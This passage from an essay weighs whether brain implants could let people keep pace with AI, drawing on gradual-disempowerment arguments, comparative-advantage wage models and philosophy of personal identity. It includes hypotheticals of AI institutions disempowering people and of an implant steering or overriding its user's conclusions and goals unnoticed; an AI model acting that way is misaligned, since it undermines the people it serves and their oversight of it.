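A human can also add accountability. The HYBRID paper assigns full responsibility for its contents to its researchers, so readers know whom to blame if it is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* discusses whether AI should replace juries. Mowshowitz accepts that AI would be more accurate, but argues that juries exist to prevent abuses and protect people's rights, and that judges are already better if accuracy is the aim. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worries that powerful people would press AI companies to slant their systems. Mowshowitz would prefer human jurors who can consult an AI and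 choose to overrule it. Such a jury might make more mistakes than the AI and still be worth having, because it is harder for one company or government to control.

This only works if the people involved pay attention. A reviewer who approves code without reading it can take the blame for a failure but does nothing to prevent it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'". People may also give up the role of setting goals, or lose it. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that many people oppose handing the future over to AI, but he expects strong pressure to do so and points out that opposing a handover is not a plan for avoiding one.

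None of these three contributions depends much on a fast connection. The couple can describe the feud in a sentence, and a juror needs time to think more than a faster way to give a verdict. Most people already take longer to work out what they want than to tell an AI. An implant would help people who can't speak or type, and perhaps those whose wishes are hard to put into words, such as an architect with a staircase in mind.

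## Could people remain above today's humans but below machines?

If people can supply goals and preferences without thinking better than AI, perhaps they don't have to keep pace with it. They could become far more capable than today's humans and let the best AI stay ahead. This intermediate condition might be comfortable if it lasted.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described four options for people in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines and perhaps live in a virtual world of their own. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as the lesser party. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers preferred integration. He thought isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. He thought inferiority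 might not work at all, because the machines would run so much faster than people, and that it threatened to make human lives less significant. He found inferiority more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.

Someone whose implants let them do a year's research in a week would still be inferior to an AI that could do it in a second. They would also be only partly integrated with machines. Chalmers expected that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. Anyone who keeps a working biological brain is therefore likely to end up below the best AI, even with excellent technology.

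### Three kinds of stability

People might call this middle position stable because the gap between enhanced humans and AI stays bounded, because enhanced humans keep their security and authority, or because they feel no pressure to change further. Any of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose a treaty froze AI at twice the ability of the best enhanced people, but the company running the AI owned every farm and power station. Although the gap would never grow, people would still depend on the company for food, and they would want any upgrade that might improve their bargaining position.

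If a country reliably guaranteed its citizens land, an income and a veto over what AI may do, they would be as safe as before even if AI became a million times more capable. They might still feel pressure to upgrade if their neighbours' children had implants and were taking most of the university places.

Chess players feel no pressure to get brain implants to keep up with the best programs, because no plausible implant would be enough. If every field went the same way, people might stop upgrading because it had become pointless, while the gap widened and they lost their say in how the world was run.

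Of the three, security matters most to people who have to live below more capable machines. Physics presumably limits every computer, which would bound the gap, but a machine at that limit could still be as far above people as people are above ants. The gap will stay small only if someone restrains AI or people somehow match its rate of improvement.

### Pressure to hand over and to upgrade

In 2017, shortly after Musk's speech in Dubai, The Conversation objected that an implant containing AI would compete with its owner's brain. As the AI improved, there would be less reason to keep the human brain involved.

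Suppose two traders have the same implant, which can find and make a trade in a thousandth of a second. One takes a second to check each of her trades, while the other lets his implant trade without checks. Unless her checks improve the trades, he will take most of the business, and she will have to stop checking to compete, even though nobody has ordered her to.

*We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 post that called for faster work on interfaces, expressed hope that people could become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. In such a mind, the human part would supply the feelings and wants, and the machine part would do most of the thinking. But people's wants can put them at a competitive disadvantage, just as slowness can. If the first trader's human part objects to some profitable trades, she will earn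 less than someone whose implant ignores such objections.

Competition can also turn an optional upgrade into a requirement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites a study of competition between states, which concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Suppose ten lawyers share 100 clients equally, and an implant lets a lawyer handle twice as many. The first to buy one takes clients from the others. Once all ten have implants, each is back to ten clients, so they have all had brain surgery without gaining any clients. A lawyer who refused the implant would have gone out of business.

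Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar outside work. As more of culture passes through AI, people may become unable to access some parts of it without AI's help, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

Kulveit and colleagues also predict that companies and workers will stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to take over, even before it does. A hospital would have little reason to pay for a surgeon's implant and two years of training if it expected a robot to do the operations within three years. People could therefore face pressure to upgrade in fields where they still compete with one another, but find nobody willing to pay for upgrades in fields where AI is about to overtake them.

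### When institutions stop needing people

This need not be dangerous if governments and markets reliably look after people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do so now largely because they need people. Citizens influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and states can't run without their work, taxes and cooperation. A government that ruined its workers would lose most of its revenue. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on this pay, is about 70%.

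Rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources, suggest what happens when this need weakens. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Kulveit and colleagues fear that profits from AI could have the same effect in many more countries. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and on whom even dictators rely.

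In this account, managers, ministers and consumers only have to keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, and no AI has to rebel. Those who refuse lose ground to the rest, and the winners use their money and influence to remove the remaining obstacles.

If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

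Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials.

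Enhanced people who are still less capable than machines might be in a position much like relative disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence but could still live well. Without that influence, they couldn't do much if the arrangement later became harmful to them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account, in which each change makes the next one easier, leaves out resistance. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Bank customers who expect their bank to fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people could organise against AI long before it took over their institutions. Jedlička borrows the historian of technology Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

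This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. But resistance works best while people have something to withhold, such as their labour. Jedlička also expects serious conflict, which could end in many ways. The possibility of resistance therefore makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't make the intermediate condition safer.

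### What could keep people secure

AI that reliably serves human interests might protect people. *We have to Upgrade* doubted that anyone could keep a much smarter, changing system aligned with people. A commenter replied that the system would keep itself aligned, because an AI that cared about people would want to go on caring about them, and added that "Alignment is not control." Similarly, a baby is safe with good parents even though it has no authority over them and could not outwit them.

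Such an AI would have to do more than obey its owner. A company's AI might follow every instruction and still help the company defeat a law that protects the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system individually isn't enough, because institutions of obedient systems can still gradually stop doing what people want.

Governments could also limit AI by requiring a human decision on important matters, restricting AI's ownership of property, or taxing AI's earnings to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit sacrifices something valuable, which gives people a reason to evade it. A country that acts alone may also fall behind. If its economy grows by 3% a year while an equally large rival economy without limits grows by 10%, the rival will be nearly four times as large after 20 years. Limits would last longer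 if the main competitors all agreed to them and could check each other's compliance.

Legal rights that don't depend on ability would protect people more directly. The law already forbids killing or robbing people who reason poorly, and a professor gets no more votes than anyone else. If people kept such rights, they would not lose their homes or their vote just because AI surpassed them. But these rights depend on institutions to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could come to draft and interpret laws that people can't understand. If people couldn't tell whether their rights had been violated, those rights would give them little protection.

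People might also keep some jobs because others prefer to have a human do them. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives entertainment, sport and companionship as examples. It also warns that no economic law guarantees there will be enough of these jobs or that they will pay well. Horses kept a similar role after cars replaced them, since people still keep them for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before.

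The philosopher Nicholas Agar would build more of the economy on this preference. His book *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* proposes a "social economy" that values humanness, alongside a digital one that values efficiency. People could keep working in the social economy however capable AI became, but only while others wanted human company and could afford it.

### Agar's case for moderation

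Agar thinks people should enhance themselves, but only moderately. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) places him between bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement, and radical transhumanists, who embrace all of it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his *Truly Human Enhancement* defines moderate enhancement as raising abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and radical enhancement as raising them far beyond that. By this definition, a condition between today's humans and machines is already radical, and Agar would have people stop well short of it.

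One of Agar's reasons is that radical enhancement could destroy much of what people value. A chess player with Deep Blue's abilities on a brain chip might win more games but would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) describes a similar worry that enhanced scientists might get closer to the truth, but ordinary scientists would no longer understand the answers to the questions they care about. Agar also fears that radical enhancement would cut people off from their past selves.

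His political worry is about moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count. Most people think it is right to save a person from a burning building before a cat. Agar argues that radically enhanced people might become "post-persons", whose interests would outweigh those of ordinary people in the same way. They might then be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for an important goal, as researchers now sacrifice animals. 49th Shelf's summary of his earlier book *Humanity's End* warns that a mixed population could lead to "tyranny of posthumans over humans". In *The perils of post persons*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says he thinks the threat is even greater than Agar allows.

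The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds much of this speculative. Very brilliant people might still find problems that challenge them, and beings with better moral judgement might treat their inferiors better than people treat animals. The argument about moral status is also weaker once superintelligent AI exists. If greater ability can give a being higher moral status, AI might acquire that status even if every human refused to upgrade. Agar's advice would keep people closer to one another but could still leave them inferior to something else.

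Brennan accepts Agar's worries but argues that moderate enhancements could add up over generations. If each generation made a small improvement, the new level would become normal, and the next generation could improve on it. Eventually, people would be far beyond today's humans, though nobody would have gone through a radical change. To keep each person's own change small, Brennan would measure it from a baseline at about age two or later and give some of the enhancements before birth or in early childhood.

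This route would be very slow. If each generation gained 15 IQ points and generations were 30 years apart, a gain of 60 points would take 120 years. People also might not keep to moderate enhancement, since each generation would have the same reasons as the last to take another step, and a family that took two steps at once would have an advantage over one that took only one.

In the 2014 *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar agreed that it is reasonable to risk death in an emergency, for example by jumping from an out-of-control car that is heading for a cliff. Someone who thinks AI poses a similar danger could use this to defend radical enhancement. But jumping makes sense only if it gets the passenger out of the car, and an enhanced person who is still far less capable than AI may be in nearly as much danger as everyone else.

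### Ten reviews for one cent

Some economists offer a more hopeful argument, which needs neither kind machines nor strict laws. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that an AI and an enhanced human can each spend an hour either proving theorems or reviewing proofs:

| | Proofs per hour | Reviews per hour | Proofs given up for each review |
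|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Enhanced human | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

Suppose an AI is 500 times as fast as a human at writing proofs and 100 times as fast at reviewing them. The human should still do the reviewing, because a review takes the AI as long as a proof but takes the human only a fifth as long. In an hour, the human can review ten proofs, which saves the AI 36 seconds, enough time to write ten more. The human could have written only two proofs in that hour, so this division of labour yields eight extra proofs.

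The principle leaves open what the human gets paid. Suppose that anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. That copy does ten reviews in 36 seconds, at a cost of one cent, so nobody has a reason to pay the human more than one cent for an hour's work. In general:

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of AI × (human's speed ÷ AI's speed)

A better implant that made the human ten times as fast would raise the hourly wage to ten cents. To earn $20 an hour, the human would have to do 20,000 reviews an hour, 20 times as many as the AI.

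The economist Noah Smith makes the strongest case for comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The human should still see the patient, because the computing power is worth more in engineering. When readers objected that computing would become very cheap, Smith replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so using AI for a minor task would always mean giving up something better.

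Smith's argument depends on AI being scarce. If nobody could make more copies of the AI in the table, and its proofs were worth $5,000 an hour, ten human reviews would save $50 of its time, so the same human work would be worth $50 an hour instead of one cent. When Smith reposted the article in 2026, he stressed that the hopeful outcome requires limits on AI that don't also apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

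*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) formalises this limit on wages. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that this power keeps growing. A person can then never earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Specialising in an essential task wouldn't protect people, because output there would stay fixed while AI's output grew elsewhere, and the economy would eventually move computers into that task too. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but their wages would still be below the cost of replacing them.

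In this model, some workers may lose, but wages as a whole don't fall below their old level, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. Labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero, because computing grows and human brainpower doesn't. At a low estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at around 10²². On these rough figures, machines would match human brainpower after about ten doublings, or about 20 with a high estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain.

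The zone without AI is a version of Chalmers's isolation, and it works only if its residents can keep enough land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, but expects AI to help expand their supply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is less optimistic. In a standard economic model where labour earns 60% of output, multiplying the supply of workers by 100 while holding everything else fixed cuts wages by 84%. AI would also produce more machines and better technology, which could raise wages for years, but the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down again once technology approached its physical limits.

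In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor, since they could keep working for less than the price of a person's food. The essay's guess is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. Smith has the same worry. Horses always had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost that work when people found more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses needed.

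Human physical work might stay valuable for longer because robots may need enormous computing power to handle objects and move around. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if computing power is scarce enough, people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing. That would help plumbers, for example, but an implant that improved their mathematics wouldn't add to this advantage.

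*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes another exception. In its model, people can earn more than an AI that beats them at every task if they are good enough at coordinating a team. In one example, some people score 6 on each of two productive skills but only 0.2 on coordination, while others score 1 on each skill and 0.9 on coordination. As AI improves, the more productive people lose their jobs, while the better coordinators join teams of AIs and stay employed. Wages fall for both groups. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an implant that made someone six times as productive might improve the wrong ability for keeping a job.

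Liability could also keep people reviewing AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will need human reviewers because unchecked work can expose the companies to claims for damages. But it ranks checking as the most vulnerable to automation of the three human roles it describes. The other two are deciding what AI should aim for and dealing with situations so new that nobody can estimate the odds.

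### What enhancement would add

Most of what would make people secure in this middle position does not require an implant. AI that cares about people can care about those without implants, and courts can enforce their rights to land and income. A limit on data centres would keep energy affordable for everyone. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing power widely, as a country might share the income from its land, and people could collect their share regardless of ability.

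Enhancement could still help people use these protections. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI to produce laws and science that people can understand. If people understood more, this rule would hold AI back less, and governments might be more willing to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. Delegates could provide some of the benefits of enhancement without surgery, though people would still have to judge whether their delegates were serving them well.

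With a lasting limit on AI, enhancement could keep the gap between people and machines bounded or even close it. Without such a limit, better implants only slow the gap's growth. Enhancement could also weaken security if only some people had it, or if the company that ran the implants could threaten to switch them off.

Institutions affect the reviewer's wages much more than the implant does. Suppose a law required a human to sign off on every proof, and each signature earned $5. An unenhanced person who reviewed one proof an hour would earn $5 an hour, and the enhanced reviewer would earn $50. Without the law, their hourly wages would be a tenth of a cent and one cent. The law therefore multiplies either person's wage by 5,000, compared with ten for the implant.

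## Would the person who keeps up still be the same person?

A reviewer who works ten times as fast after surgery is presumably still the same person. Keeping pace with AI would take much larger additions, and those may do most of the thinking. Any addition small enough to leave the person intact may therefore be too small to match AI.

Suppose Ana, who advises a city council on transport, has an implant that stores phone numbers. A few years later, an update lets it draft arguments. When she decides the city should build a tram line, the implant writes the case for it. After another update, it chooses the conclusions too. It compares the tram with a larger bus fleet, and Ana finds herself convinced that buses are better.

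Let *B* be the amount of thinking Ana's brain can do in an hour and *M* the amount the best AI can do. If the brain's work and the implant's simply add up, she matches the AI when the two together reach *M*. At that point:

her brain's share of her thinking = *B* ÷ *M*

The share is 10% against an AI ten times as capable as her brain, and 0.1% against one a thousand times as capable. It halves each time the AI's capability doubles.

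The two may not simply add together. The wires that Benson-Tilsen proposed between brain regions could be a small addition with a large effect. They would avoid the dilemma until the improved brain reached its own limit, after which Ana would again need a machine to do the rest.

### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might end their own lives without realising it. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) described someone much like Ana, who adds a chip for working memory, then another that connects to the internet, and later more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asked. She also warned in the Financial Times that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind" (reported in The Next Web, 2019).

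Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, uses the example of a café's espresso machine, which is still the same machine after the barista turns it off, but not after it melts. Some of its properties are therefore essential, meaning that it can't lose them and still exist. If people have essential properties too, and an enhancement removed one, the person with the sharper mind would be somebody else. Anyone who enhances themselves for their own benefit needs to know which properties are essential, and philosophers disagree about that.

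The objection concerns numerical identity, or being one and the same individual. A man who stops drinking may seem like a different person to his friends, but he is the same individual and still owes his old debts. Similarity isn't enough for numerical identity. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

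### Three views of survival

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured psychological theories of identity and 17% biological ones. Another 12% thought identity depends on some further fact, such as a soul. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the issue or held some other view.

According to biological theories, a person survives as long as their brain or living body does, even though its matter changes over time. Ana's implant sits beside healthy tissue, so she survives every update, including the update that lets the implant choose her conclusions. But if Ana is her brain or body, the implant is only attached to her, so it is the implant, rather than Ana, that keeps up with AI.

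An implant that replaced brain tissue would be more dangerous on this view. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) warn that at some point so little of the brain would remain that the person would have died. They recommend devices that support healthy tissue without replacing it or moving its work to the cloud. They add that even these devices could change someone too much to remain the same person, depending on which properties turn out to be essential.

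Psychological theories instead base identity on continuity of memory, belief and character. Schneider tests them with an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to capture an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If identity depends on shared memory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. This is a contradiction, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

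The usual solution is to count a chain of overlapping links, so the general is the same person as the boy because the officer connects them. Ana's phone numbers don't threaten such a chain. Turner and Schneider think a memory device could even strengthen it by bringing back things its owner would have forgotten. Drafts don't change her beliefs unless she accepts them. If the implant changes her mind about one policy a month, for reasons that fit with her other views, the chain probably holds, as it does for people who change their minds after reading a book. If one update replaced all her moral and political views overnight, the chain might break.

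Many enhancements fall between these cases. Schneider doesn't know whether a working-memory chip for law school or a new sense such as echolocation would be too sharp a break. If psychological theories of identity are right, slow change is safer, but someone trying to match AI can't choose how fast to change. If AI's abilities double in a year, Ana's have to double too, whether or not she has had time to absorb the last update.

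Some psychological theorists, including Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, think that remaining the same person also requires connecting your memories into a story of your own life. Turner and Schneider suggest that if software edits pictures from a lifelog, a wearable camera, into such a story, the result might be a biography instead of an autobiography. If Ana's implant chooses buses and also supplies her account of why she changed her mind, she may no longer be the author of her own story. But others might reply that people only need to be able to tell their story, whoever helped them compose it.

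Copying is the biggest problem for psychological theories. In Nautilus, an excerpt from Schneider's book *Artificial You* retells the novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has his mind copied into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but finds himself still in the scanner with his incurable brain tumour. Both versions remember being Jake, but they can't be one person. Schneider infers that having the right mental pattern isn't enough to be the same person. A person may also have to follow a continuous path through space and time, which the android didn't.

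This objection is strong against moving a mind into a computer but much weaker against an implant, because Ana's life continues without a break through every operation and update. In her case, Schneider's worry is that enough changes might add up to a different person, which is far less certain than the claim that a copy isn't the original.

Derek Parfit, whose work strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion, thought that identity isn't what matters in survival. In one thought experiment, surgeons move the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies, and both resulting people remember the original life. They can't both be the original person, because then they would be the same person as each other. But if only one half had survived, we would probably say that the person had lived. It would be strange to say that the person died just because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded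 that what matters is psychological continuity, whether or not it comes with identity.

The connections that make up this continuity can be stronger or weaker. If Ana still loves the same people and still wants a city where her mother can reach the hospital without a car, much of what matters has survived, no matter what did the calculations. Much has been lost if she remembers all this but no longer cares, even with her brain untouched. On Parfit's view, there is no moment at which Ana would cease to exist, but she could still lose more than she gains.

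### Replacing parts and adding parts

Chalmers gives an argument that people could survive even the complete replacement of their brains. In his thought experiment, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did.

1. Replacing 1% of a brain with parts that do the same job leaves the same person.
2. If this is true of every replacement, the person with an entirely silicon brain after 100 months is still Dave.
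3. So Dave survives.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that one small replacement kills Dave. The steps could be as small as a single neuron, and if replacing one neuron kills Dave, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us. A critic could say that Dave survives to a smaller degree after each step, but Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this over the simpler view that he lives on.

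Chalmers similarly argues that Dave would stay conscious as circuits replaced his brain tissue. Because the circuits send the same signals as the tissue did, Dave would behave normally and say that nothing had changed. If his experience were fading, he would be badly mistaken about it without showing any sign, which Chalmers thinks is far less likely than Dave staying conscious.

Schneider proposes testing this by putting chips into brain areas responsible for consciousness and asking patients whether anything is missing. The test could expose a faulty chip. But if a chip reproduced every signal, including those that control speech, the patient would give the same answers whether or not they were still conscious. Turner and Schneider accept that such a test couldn't settle whether the patient was still the same person, because even a copy would sincerely claim to be the original.

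In a 2008 paper, Schneider used nearly the same series of 1% replacements to reach the opposite conclusion. She argued that the final silicon brain is only a replica because, like a teleporter's copy, it has the old pattern in new matter. No percentage could plausibly mark where the person ended and the replica began, so she concluded that something must be wrong with identifying people by their patterns. Someone who thinks Dave survives can reply that it matters how the silicon brain came about. A ship seems to remain the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a different ship.

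Even if Dave survives, he is no more intelligent, because every new part does the old part's job. The argument therefore supports replacing a brain but not enhancing one. Ana's updates have to do more than her brain did, so each one changes how she thinks. Suppose each adds 5% to her total capacity. No single update seems large enough to make her someone else, but after 100 of them she has about 130 times her original capacity, and her brain supplies less than 1% of it.

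In a brief, separate discussion of enhancement, Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that a person survives having their mind overhauled one component at a time, if there is reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Childhood is a good argument for his view, since a three-year-old can become an engineer through thousands of small improvements and nobody thinks the child has died. But the engineer's abilities developed in the child's own brain, while most of Ana's come from a company's product and are hers only if that product can become part of her.

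### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that objects outside the skull can become part of a person's mind. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he checks his notebook, because it serves the same function as her memory.

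Clark and Chalmers apply the same rule to thinking in progress. If we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should call it thinking wherever it happens. Tetris players take about a second to rotate a shape in their minds, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and use the rotation button. Some use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that if a neural implant did this rotation, we would count it as part of the player's thinking, so we should count the button too.

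They list four features that make Otto's notebook such a clear case. Ana's implant shares some of them, depending on what it does:

| Feature | Phone numbers | Draft arguments | Chosen conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She regularly relies on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She can get the information easily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She accepts it automatically | Yes | No, she checks it | Yes |
| It is there because she consciously accepted it earlier | Yes | No | No |

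The phone numbers belong to Ana's memory as much as the address belongs to Otto's. The drafts are more like a colleague's suggestions until she accepts them. The chosen conclusions have every feature except Ana's earlier acceptance, and Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs that, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. If it doesn't, an implant becomes more clearly part of Ana's mind when she stops checking its output.

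The link doesn't have to be fast, either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She takes longer to recall the museum's address, but she still believes the museum is there. If they are right, a person could merge with a reliable device by carrying it everywhere. Musk's high-bandwidth interface would then make the merged mind faster, but the merger wouldn't depend on it.

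### The same AI without Ana

If the implant is part of Ana, its abilities are hers, and she may outperform any AI weaker than the one in her head. But the implant's manufacturer could run the same AI on a server without her. If that AI scores 90 on some test and Ana's brain adds nothing, she also scores 90, whether or not the implant counts as part of her.

A national chess federation could have the best player in the world by admitting a computer program as a member, but its human members would be no better at chess. Similarly, counting an AI as part of a person's extended mind can make that person as capable as the AI, even if their brain adds nothing. Ana would beat the same AI running alone only if her brain improved the results, which people do less reliably as AI gets better.

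It may still matter who gets the credit. Michael Sandel, one of the philosophers who worry that enhancement diminishes achievement, argues that a more powerful enhancement shifts our admiration from its user to its maker. Gordon and Seth think the strength of this worry depends partly on how deeply the device is integrated into the user's mind and what skill the user brings to it. Ana might therefore deserve more credit for using an implant she has spent many years learning to use well than for using one that just gives her the answer.

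Calling the implant part of Ana could also change her rights. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a company switched off Ana's implant over an unpaid bill, it might then be injuring her, not just withdrawing a service.

Supporters of merging could reply that they don't need Ana to beat the AI on the server. They would rather have powerful intelligence belong to people, with their own lives and concerns, than to machines that may not care about anyone. That would be an advantage even if both systems scored 90. But the combined mind would have to keep pursuing Ana's goals, and an implant that can choose her conclusions might change those goals too.

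### Whose wants are they?

Gordon and Seth compare several views of what it means to be true to oneself. If everyone has a fixed core of natural traits, an implant that alters those traits makes its owner less authentic. If authenticity means living by values one has thought about and accepted, Ana can remain authentic with an implant that serves those values. On a third view, there is no single stable self, only a constantly changing experience of selfhood. Ana could then remain true to a changing self, but an implant might speed up the changes or steer them towards what its manufacturer wants.

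They give the example of someone who gets an implant to stop having an addictive personality. This seems harmless if the person wanted the change beforehand, but less so if the implant produced the desire to change. Ana could easily face this problem if she asks her implant to draft the arguments for and against letting it choose her conclusions. If she then agrees to the update, it will be hard to tell how much of the decision was her own.

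An implant can also reduce Ana's control more directly, by misreading a command or overriding it without her noticing. When it works well, she faces the opposite risk, which Sandel and others call hyperagency. People will hold her responsible for more because she can do more, and she will have fewer excuses. If the buses fail, the council may blame her more than it would blame an unenhanced adviser, even though she made fewer of the decisions herself.

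People who use brain-computer interfaces today have mixed experiences of control. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* contrasts a view of users as "active operators", who value what a device lets them do, with reports of users feeling alienated and not in control.

### Reports from people with brain stimulators

Deep-brain stimulation provides some evidence of how a brain implant can affect someone's character. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some Parkinson's patients have developed hypersexuality after treatment and some have reported more apathy. Patients and their families don't always agree about what has happened. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients insist that they haven't changed, while others feel that stimulation has restored the more energetic person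 they used to be.

For people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a change in character may be part of getting better. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that suppressing obsessive thoughts can give patients the mental clarity to act more as they want. So a change that alarms relatives might feel to the patient like becoming themselves again.

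Researchers dispute how common these changes are, and most of their publications on the question contain no new data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 publications from the previous ten years. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries or similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

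Better trials might not settle whether deep brain stimulation itself changes personality. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied to Gilbert and colleagues, who had questioned the evidence for such changes. They agreed that ethical claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's team wanted could show whether stimulation causes the changes directly. Suppose a man's tremor stops, he goes back to work, and he becomes impatient with the wife who used to look after him. The stimulation may have altered his temper directly, or it may only have stopped the tremor, and the changes in his life that followed made him impatient.

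The numbers also depend on what counts as personality. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a definition broad enough to include basic sensory and motor processes. By that definition, any treatment that steadies a tremor affects the patient's personality.

These stimulators treat illness and don't do any of their users' thinking, so they are only a partial guide to a merger with AI. But if even some of the reports are right, the size of a device is a poor measure of how much it changes someone. A few electrodes may alter what a patient wants, whereas an implant holding every phone number in the country would leave Ana much as she was. She might hand over a great deal of calculation and remain herself, as long as she kept forming her own aims and judgements. But her judgement would then be limited by her brain, and an AI with better judgement would still be ahead of her.

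Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sure people learn about the dispute over identity before they buy brain enhancements, much as many American clinics require counselling before a genetic test. Ana would need to think about it before the operation, because an implant that could make her believe buses were better could also make her believe she hadn't changed.

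## What could enhancement achieve without keeping pace?

Enhanced people could affect how AI turns out even if they kept up with it only briefly, because their early decisions could have lasting effects. Shulman expected AI to leave enhanced people behind after a few weeks or months. He thought enhancement would be valuable mainly for improving early decisions, such as how to align the first human-level general AI.

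*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay by niplav, credits Robbo (2021) with dividing the possible benefits of interfaces into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Alignment aid means using brain recordings to help developers build AI that does what people want. Niplav found no clear public explanation of how merging would make AI safe, and concluded that most proposals amount to faster interaction with a computer. If an interface makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. Enhancement and alignment aid could still be useful if they helped people before then.

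### A few exceptional people

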